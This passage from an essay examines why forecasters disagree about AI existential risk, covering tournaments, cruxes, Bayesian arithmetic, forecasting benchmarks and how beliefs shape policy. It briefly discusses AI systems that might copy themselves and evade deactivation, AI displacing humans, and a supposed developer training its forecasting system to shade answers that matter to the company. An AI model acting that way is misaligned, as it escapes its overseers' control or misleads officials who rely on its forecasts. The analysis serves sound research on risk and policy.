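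Ignorance may explain more of the disagreement among people who haven't spent 80 hours on the subject. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. But the survey doesn't show that reading about safety would worry them, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. The sceptics who compared forecasts did not become much more worried after reading about the subject.

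Other commenters disagreed about what to conclude from how little the sceptics changed their forecasts. One objected that people chosen for their disagreement are a poor test of whether an argument is persuasive. Another, a superforecaster who had taken part in the tournament, replied that the institute hadn't chosen the tournament's superforecasters for their scepticism, and that they had barely changed their forecasts either. Both points are fair. The tournament tested a broad group, but only briefly, and the collaboration's more thorough test used a selected group, so a broad group with eight weeks to spend on AI might still behave differently.

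### What would change their minds

Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes", and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was "yes". The researchers could then work out the probability if the answer was "no", because a consistent person's estimates satisfy

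estimate now = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

One concerned participant, with the alias Yael, put the risk at 22.9%. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. Yael gave this a 31.5% chance. A "yes" would raise Yael's estimate of the risk to 30.5%, and a "no" would lower it to 19.4%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, is Yael's current 22.9% (0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4).

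The equation implies that people cannot expect evidence to move them in a known direction. Yael's estimate might rise by 7.6 points or fall by 3.5, but the fall is enough likelier that the expected change is zero. Anyone who expected the evidence to make them more worried on average should already be more worried. Cowen and Hanson's test with the age of a car relied on the same principle. The principle also limits how likely a sceptic can think a large rise is. Someone at 0.1% cannot, without contradiction, see more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, since that alone would bring the average above 0.1%.

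Rosenberg and colleagues measured cruxes in two ways. "Value of information" is how much a person expects an answer to change their own estimate in either direction, and "value of discrimination" is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people. The METR question had one of the highest values of discrimination they found. It would work like this for the middle pair in the ranking, Yael and a sceptic with the alias Blake.

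| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance, and the researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a single forecast of about 22%. The expected gap once the answer is known is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. On the researchers' measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, learning the answer would be expected to close 5.35% of the gap.

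A "yes" would leave this pair further apart, so all of their expected convergence comes from a "no", which nobody can confirm before the end of 2030. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to the finding, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it 25%. If 25% is right, the sceptic's estimate should rise on average to about 0.3% (0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%). People can therefore expect their opponents' estimates to move in a known direction, even though they can't expect this of their own. Here the expected movement is tiny compared with the gap between the two sides.

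The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question could bring them much closer, because if one could, they would already disagree less. This doesn't have to be true mathematically. In the institute's counterexample, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so they will almost agree once they know whether it happened.

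The real participants found no such question, because they disagreed about what the answers would mean. They considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. But even a perfect forecast of growth would settle very little between them, because ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group itself split six to five. Some participants took rapid growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

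Even the METR question had this problem. One sceptic said the systems might only barely have the three abilities, and a "yes" would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Some concerned participants said a "yes" would make them less worried, because evaluators would have caught the danger in time.

The two groups also trusted different people. Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether other superforecasters would become more worried. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, one of the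 five researchers, sees a 50% chance of a disastrous end if developers press ahead as fast as they can. His estimate will impress people who already trusted him. This pattern supports Shulman's proposal that rival groups should each have AI advisers built by people they trust, since a single forecaster might persuade only one side.

### The same danger in different centuries

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. These are the median probabilities that at least one would happen (medians don't add up exactly).

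| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them in 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome within 1,000 years at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%, but the concerned group expected it this century. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

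The sceptics gave several reasons for the 405-year difference. They thought the last few per cent of tasks might be the important ones, as with self-driving cars. Robots might also improve much more slowly than software, and an AI would need a way to act in the physical world to take control of it. The sceptics also saw a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, perhaps because of the cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

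How much the timing of a danger matters depends partly on how much weight people give future generations. A later danger also leaves more time to prepare, so people who care equally about the distant future could still disagree about whether to act now.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups differed in their assumptions about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. These look like the different priors that prevent Aumann's theorem from applying. One commenter objected that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a long argument, so the concerned group may have relied on theory because its position required it, not because of temperament. If so, better evidence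 about AI might still persuade the sceptics, though another eight weeks of theoretical debate probably wouldn't.

People whose risk estimates differ widely can still favour similar policies. Several sceptics considered their own low estimates alarming. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. Someone who would act on a probability that low would already agree with the concerned group about what to do.

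### Shared policies without shared forecasts

Two groups of authors found agreement of this kind in 2025. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July, members of both groups spent a two-day workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In November, they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk.

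Both sides agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and that in 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight reliably. They also agreed that if "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can, arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. They disagreed about whether it would arrive that soon. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it soon, and thought that people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

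The policies they share are fairly substantial:

- Governments and companies should invest in alignment research, but also build safeguards that work if alignment fails.
- Nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test AI systems during and after training.
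- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should employ people who can track AI progress, and should watch for a company that is improving its AI very rapidly in secret.
- AI products should generally spread through the economy, which brings benefits and helps people learn about the risks.

Both groups of authors support audits whichever of them is right about the future, so their agreement would survive a better forecast, unlike Alma and Carl's agreement on a pause in the threshold test. People with very different estimates can accept these policies because, like sheltering from Pielke's tornado, they impose a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

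The list contains no pause, no limit on how capable AI may become and no treaty. Those policies have much larger downsides, so support for them depends on forecasts the authors disagree about. The authors also disagree about alignment. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think it is essential for strong AGI because they expect other safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust other means of control more. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

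Forecasters who agree can also be wrong. The authors jointly expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction looked doubtful within a year.

### One year's progress, three views

AI's progress in mathematics helped to change the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers. In June 2025 he published an essay titled *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026).

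Patel noted that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in autumn 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI is strongest in the parts of mathematics where it can check its answers. Patel argued that AI research is similar, because developers can test an idea by experiment and care more about whether it works than about the theory behind it. He also cited METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from using AI.

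Patel quoted an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the prize problem without either ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also answered a reader who used AI at work every day and was "not seeing this at all". He accepted that AI's difficulty in learning on the job makes it less useful for most office work. Their evidence was therefore compatible, but they disagreed about whose was the better guide to AI research.

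The factual view predicts this kind of change. Patel says he changed his mind over three months of debating people and watching the results come in, and nothing in his account suggests that his values changed. But he is one person, and others who followed the same events changed their views less.

Two weeks later he interviewed Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In Patel's summary (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil saw about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about whether AI systems, without more computing power or new real-world data, could keep improving AI software fast enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought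 the evidence was too weak to justify high confidence.

Patel had expected a debate, but Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he thought they would. Both said that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, that society needed a serious plan in either case, and that antagonising China was a mistake if safety would require a global treaty. They still disagreed about slowing down. Erdil thought it was too early to pause, while Kokotajlo expected people to lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially. They also disagreed about how well humans would be treated by AI systems that greatly outnumber and outthink them, which an accurate date for superintelligence would not answer.

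Kokotajlo's forecasts show how hard it is to predict how one's views will change. In April 2025 his median date for strong AGI was 2028, and by November 2025 it was 2030. A year later he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. His timeline clearly lengthened and then shortened, although strong AGI and fully automated AI research are not quite the same event.

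### How long a factual dispute can last

People can disagree for years about a purely factual question even if they interpret every new piece of evidence in the same way. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

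Suppose a sceptic and a concerned participant start from their groups' final medians and agree on the strength of any new evidence. The strength is how many times more likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

| Shared evidence | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring, by a factor of 10 | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2 points |
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points |
| Alarming, by a factor of 10 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 points |
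| Alarming, by a factor of 100 | 11% | 96% | 85 points |
| Alarming, by a factor of 1,000 | 55% | 99.6% | 45 points |

The concerned participant's odds remain 208 times the sceptic's in every row. Good news quickly narrows the gap between their two estimates, while bad news widens it at first and narrows it only when there is a great deal of it. For the same reason, the METR question would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael only if the answer were "no".

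If both have a threshold of 10%, they begin on opposite sides of it. Reassuring evidence with a strength of ten would be enough for both to favour proceeding, but alarming evidence would need a strength of nearly 100 for both to favour waiting.

Evidence that strong is rare. If METR found none of the dangerous abilities by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe only from 25% to about 23%. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would put that risk at 1.3%, still well below a threshold of 10%. Companies and governments will probably have to make many of their largest decisions about AI before they have evidence that could settle the argument.

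## Whether forecasts can answer the questions that divide people

Leaders could manage without conclusive evidence if forecasters gave them probabilities they had reason to believe. A question is forecastable only if forecasters can show, by their results on similar questions, that their probabilities deserve belief. Some disputed questions about AI are forecastable. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* described a disagreement between the commentators Nate Silver, who thought AI would need 10–15 years to catch up with the best human forecasters, and Tyler Cowen, who thought it would need one or two. Within a year, public tests had largely settled the matter in Cowen's favour. Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is just as factual, but nobody can build up a record of predicting extinctions.

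### How good AI forecasters have become

In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced a regularly updated test of 1,000 questions about future events and found that expert forecasters beat the best AI model. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first that month, with an overall score of 69.3 according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, but Cassi AI's system, the best AI entry, was very close behind. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap that large about 41% of the time.

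Some ForecastBench questions are generated by software from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and often concern one-off events that call for more judgement. AI matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026 but took longer on the others. That spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.039 on prediction-site questions and the best AI 0.059. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always gave 80% to whatever turned out to happen would score 0.04, and one who always gave it 76% would score 0.058. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions too.

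Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the comparison, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable over time. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that entrants receive the current market price with each prediction-site question, and that by August 2026 none, human or AI, had reliably beaten it. A system could therefore do well on these questions mostly by copying the price, but leaders usually face choices that have no market price.

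Metaculus compares people and AI on the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Typical spring questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. On questions like these, which resolve within weeks or months, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people.

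### How well forecasters predict AI

Forecasters have a worse record on AI itself. By autumn 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities participants gave to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
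| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One mistake about the general pace of AI could explain every row, so the rows are weaker evidence than four separate failures would be. The participants also overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

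One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that predictions of that year's test scores were mostly close. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer the top human and AI forecasters had seen only a 5% chance of this happening that year.

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has tracked such expectations through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts all agreed, leaders would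 still have to plan for a wide range of futures.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. Experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the idea that forecasts mainly follow commercial interests, although only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of the five leading AI companies.

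By spring 2026 the panel's views had shifted. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute again asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months, without the long debates of the earlier experiments. The factual view predicts this narrowing, but panellists were rating how important AI will be, not how dangerous.

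The next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. For a leader with a threshold of 5%, the decision would depend on the pace of progress, and forecasts of that pace can be scored within a few years.

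### What did 23% mean?

The institute asked LEAP experts what percentage of their panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of how AI had progressed. The average answer was 23%. The institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also treated the figure as the probability of that scenario.

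The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that these questions have different answers. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose an expert does think rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expert's best answer to the institute's question is then

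0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

By the same arithmetic, an expert who held this opinion of the panel and answered 23% would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. Some respondents probably answered the simpler question by mistake, as one superforecaster admitted doing.

The institute corrected its wording and said that its main findings didn't depend on this figure. It defended asking about the panel by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. Those points are reasonable, but a minister who read the original sentence could not have known whether a typical expert's real estimate was closer to 4% or 23%.

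### Why some factual questions resist forecasting

Forecasters improve by finding out when they are wrong. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed, so anyone who expected slow progress could learn from it immediately. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% may wait decades for such feedback. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) accordingly describes superforecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

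A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition doesn't occur. If governments never pause AI development for two years, nobody can check a forecast of what would follow such a pause. Even when the condition does occur, the forecast may mislead. Suppose there is an even chance that researchers discover something alarming about AI. If they do, the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a pause and 20% with one. If they don't, it is 4% without a pause and 2% with one. Governments pause in 80% of the alarming cases and 10% of the others. An accurate forecaster will then give an 18% chance of catastrophe if governments pause and 9% if they don't. A pause always reduces the risk in this example, but the forecasts make pausing look about twice as dangerous as not pausing, because governments mostly pause after alarming discoveries, when the risk is already higher.

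Alexander describes a possible remedy in which AI forecasts many combinations of circumstances and compares cases that differ only in the decision. To test whether AI can do this, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed. When the institute tested ordinary conditional forecasts around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on other questions. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

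Forecasts can also change the behaviour they predict. Some LEAP panellists gave low estimates of catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protections first. If a credible forecast of 10% had the same effect, the catastrophe might never happen, and critics would say that the forecasters had exaggerated. A forecast that is low because people are expected to act may also discourage them from acting. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) compares this to an asteroid that people would certainly divert. The chance of extinction would be close to zero, but only if people didn't treat that low chance as a reason not to divert the asteroid.

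People also use the same term for different events. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because Metaculus defined parity by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams. Under LEAP's definition of AGI, AI must outperform a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost, and most panellists must agree that it has arrived. If that happens this century, the median expert expects it in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. All these forecasts could be accurate, so two politicians quoting different ones could believe they disagreed about the facts when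 they were only using different definitions of AGI.

Narrow definitions can also exclude relevant events. LEAP experts gave an even chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict an AI system's release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because the company had already released them.

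### Should extinction probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard existing estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They see neither comparable past events nor a tested theory to base such estimates on, which leaves only personal judgement. By contrast, an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining data on thousands of small impacts with physics. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter of superforecasters put it at practically zero.

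They argue that a good record on other questions wouldn't show whom to believe, because ordinary scores barely detect mistakes about rare events. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1%. That floor adds at most 0.0001 to the expected Brier score on a question, and it affects only one question in a hundred if probabilities are evenly spread. Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, so it would take around a trillion questions to tell the two apart confidently.

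This exaggerates the difficulty, because a tester could use only rare events. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million, the forecaster should expect about three to happen, but almost certainly none would. That would be fairly strong evidence that the forecaster overstates the chance of rare events. But a record on rare storms or bank failures would still reveal little about the forecaster's accuracy on AI, so the lack of comparable events is the more serious problem.

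Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify it to them, and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Someone could agree with all their forecasts and still think the burden should fall on whoever creates the danger, so this part of the dispute is about values.

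A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who call a risk "negligible" are already estimating it, only less clearly. The threshold test supports this, since a government that sets a threshold of 10% and lets companies proceed is acting as if the risk were below 10%. The philosopher Adam Elga similarly argues in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that anyone who says a rational person can do without precise probabilities must explain how that person should choose, and he thinks no acceptable explanation exists. But the government's decision shows only that it is treating the risk as below 10%, which doesn't give anyone a reason to trust a specific figure such as 3%.

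Narayanan and Kapoor respond by favoring policies that help across a wide range of risks. This works for precautions with few downsides but not for a long pause. They reject restrictions on AI development partly because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk of extinction. But that is also a prediction about an unprecedented event, as another reader of their essay objected, so the same uncertainty applies to it.

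The Metaculus reply accidentally shows how easily people mishandle tiny probabilities. It describes a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. The slip supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion of precise-looking figures, but nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had merely called the risk negligible.

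### Trusting an adviser

xAI and Google DeepMind have both entered systems that rank close to the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Both companies could lose a great deal if governments limited AI development, so an official might hesitate to ask their systems whether to do so. A good public record would only partly reassure the official. Suppose a developer trained its system to answer 2% instead of 5% on the one question in a hundred that affected the company most. This would add about 0.0009 to the expected Brier score of that question and 0.000009 to the average, far too little for anyone to notice. It could still change the decision of a leader whose threshold was 3%. This is a reason for caution and not evidence that any company has done it.

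Critics and supporters of AI forecasting have interests too. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, abandoned an earlier view that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now works with a company that builds AI forecasters. Readers can assess this change of view without judging de Neufville's motives by checking the Metaculus Cup standings, where bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026. They have no such standings for forecasts of what a pause would do.

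Shulman's proposal that rivals build their own AI advisers would help more against deliberate bias than against errors that all the advisers share. Human and AI forecasters both underestimated the chance of a Millennium Prize solution, so two governments whose advisers agreed about AI might have made the same mistake.

A forecaster's record on short-run questions also gives little guidance about whether to trust their long-run estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. This was a weak test, because only 38 questions had resolved and the groups were about equally accurate. More questions resolve in 2030, which should allow a better test.

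Forecasts of AI milestones are a better guide to later milestones. Narayanan, who co-wrote the first LEAP paper, accepts this, and the Metaculus reply suggests trusting people less if AI's progress keeps surprising them. A leader could therefore reasonably rely on an adviser with a good forecasting record to judge whether progress by 2030 will be slow or rapid. But no adviser has a record that could show whether the risk of catastrophe is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

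## Whether correcting beliefs changes policy choices

A leader who trusts a forecast may still not act on it. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that gave heads of government or AI companies a forecast about AI and recorded what they then decided. But researchers have studied how beliefs affect the policy choices of economists, members of the public, mayors and national security officials, mostly on subjects other than AI.

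### Economists and AI experts

Milton Friedman expected people who agreed about a policy's effects to mostly agree about the policy. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba tested this in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998). In the summer of 1996, they surveyed 65 labour economists and 69 public economists (who study taxes and government spending) at 40 leading American research universities. The economists said how strongly they favoured or opposed policies in their own field, estimated relevant facts, such as how many teenagers lose their jobs when the minimum wage rises, and answered four questions about values, such as whether equality matters more than efficiency.

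At least three-quarters of the economists took the same side on only one of 13 proposals, a higher petrol tax. Their values predicted their positions much better than their estimates did. In the working-paper version, *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), the typical correlation between labour economists' values and their policy positions was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical correlation between a position and a relevant estimate was only 0.19. For public economists, the figures were 0.35 and 0.15.

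The next table shows how much of the variation in some of these positions the estimates and the values could each account for alone.

| Policy | Factual estimates | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 1% | 53% |
| Make it easier to form unions | 7% | 50% |
| End federal job training | 8% | 40% |
| End affirmative action | 18% | 32% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 13% | 17% |
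| Fund schools from state instead of local taxes | 23% | 6% |

Friedman used the minimum wage as an example. Fuchs and colleagues found that economists who expected it to destroy more jobs were not significantly more opposed to raising it. The relationship became significant when they removed one extreme answer, but not when they also controlled for the economists' values.

Labour economists also agreed on a fact about unions without agreeing on policy. At least half of them estimated that unions raise wages by between 10% and 15%. Fuchs and colleagues credit this unusually close agreement to H. Gregg Lewis, an economist who spent many years reconciling conflicting studies. Yet they were split over a rule that would make unions easier to form. A large effect on wages can be a reason to support unions, because it moves money to workers, or to oppose them, because it distorts the labour market.

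In the dispute over school funding, by contrast, economists favoured state funding if they thought it raised test scores, and their values made little difference. Perhaps few of them cared which level of government paid, as long as children learned more. A forecast is more likely to settle this kind of dispute.

These results probably understate the importance of facts. Someone who favours redistribution may do so partly because they expect it to reduce crime or keep families together, and those are predictions. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledged that their values questions could also be described as general policy preferences, which would naturally predict specific ones. They also asked about only a few of the facts that matter for each policy. They compared different people at one time, so they couldn't observe how an economist would respond to learning that an estimate was wrong.

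Changing the estimates might itself be difficult, because experts who are already very sure of their estimates have little reason to consult a forecaster. Fuchs and colleagues asked each economist for a range that they were 95% sure contained the true value. On the typical labour question, 29% of these ranges excluded the median estimate of the economist's peers. If that median was close to the true value, only about 5% should have excluded it.

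AI experts' technical beliefs are related to what they want developers to do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, those who wanted ever more powerful AI as fast as possible held clearly different technical beliefs from those who thought nobody should ever build AGI. This fits the view that these disputes are factual, but wanting fast progress could also lead people to technical beliefs that justify it. Participants also read short texts about AI risk, but none of the texts significantly changed their beliefs, so this part of the survey couldn't show whether new beliefs would have changed which policies they favored.

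Comparing groups that already make the same forecast can show whether they also support the same policies, without having to change anyone's beliefs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three policies.

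Different values may explain this, or the economists may have expected a job guarantee to do more damage. Karger and colleagues asked people to predict how six policies would affect growth and employment, so a fairer test would compare people who agree on those predictions too. The study also found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive. So even perfect forecasts of AI's abilities would leave most of that disagreement in place.

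### The public

Experiments on the public can show what happens after a belief changes. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 participants. On average, they thought about 85% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. Some then read that the true figure is 97%, while a control group read an unrelated message. The table gives the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, this difference implies where the average reader of the consensus message would rank within the control group.

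| Outcome | Effect | Average reader ranks above |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% of the control group |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message corrected the belief it addressed, but had much less effect on people's own views about the climate and little or none on the policies they wanted. The policy result is uncertain, since the data are compatible with an effect as large as 0.08. People on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates by more than others did, mostly because their estimates had been further from the truth, so political resistance doesn't explain the pattern.

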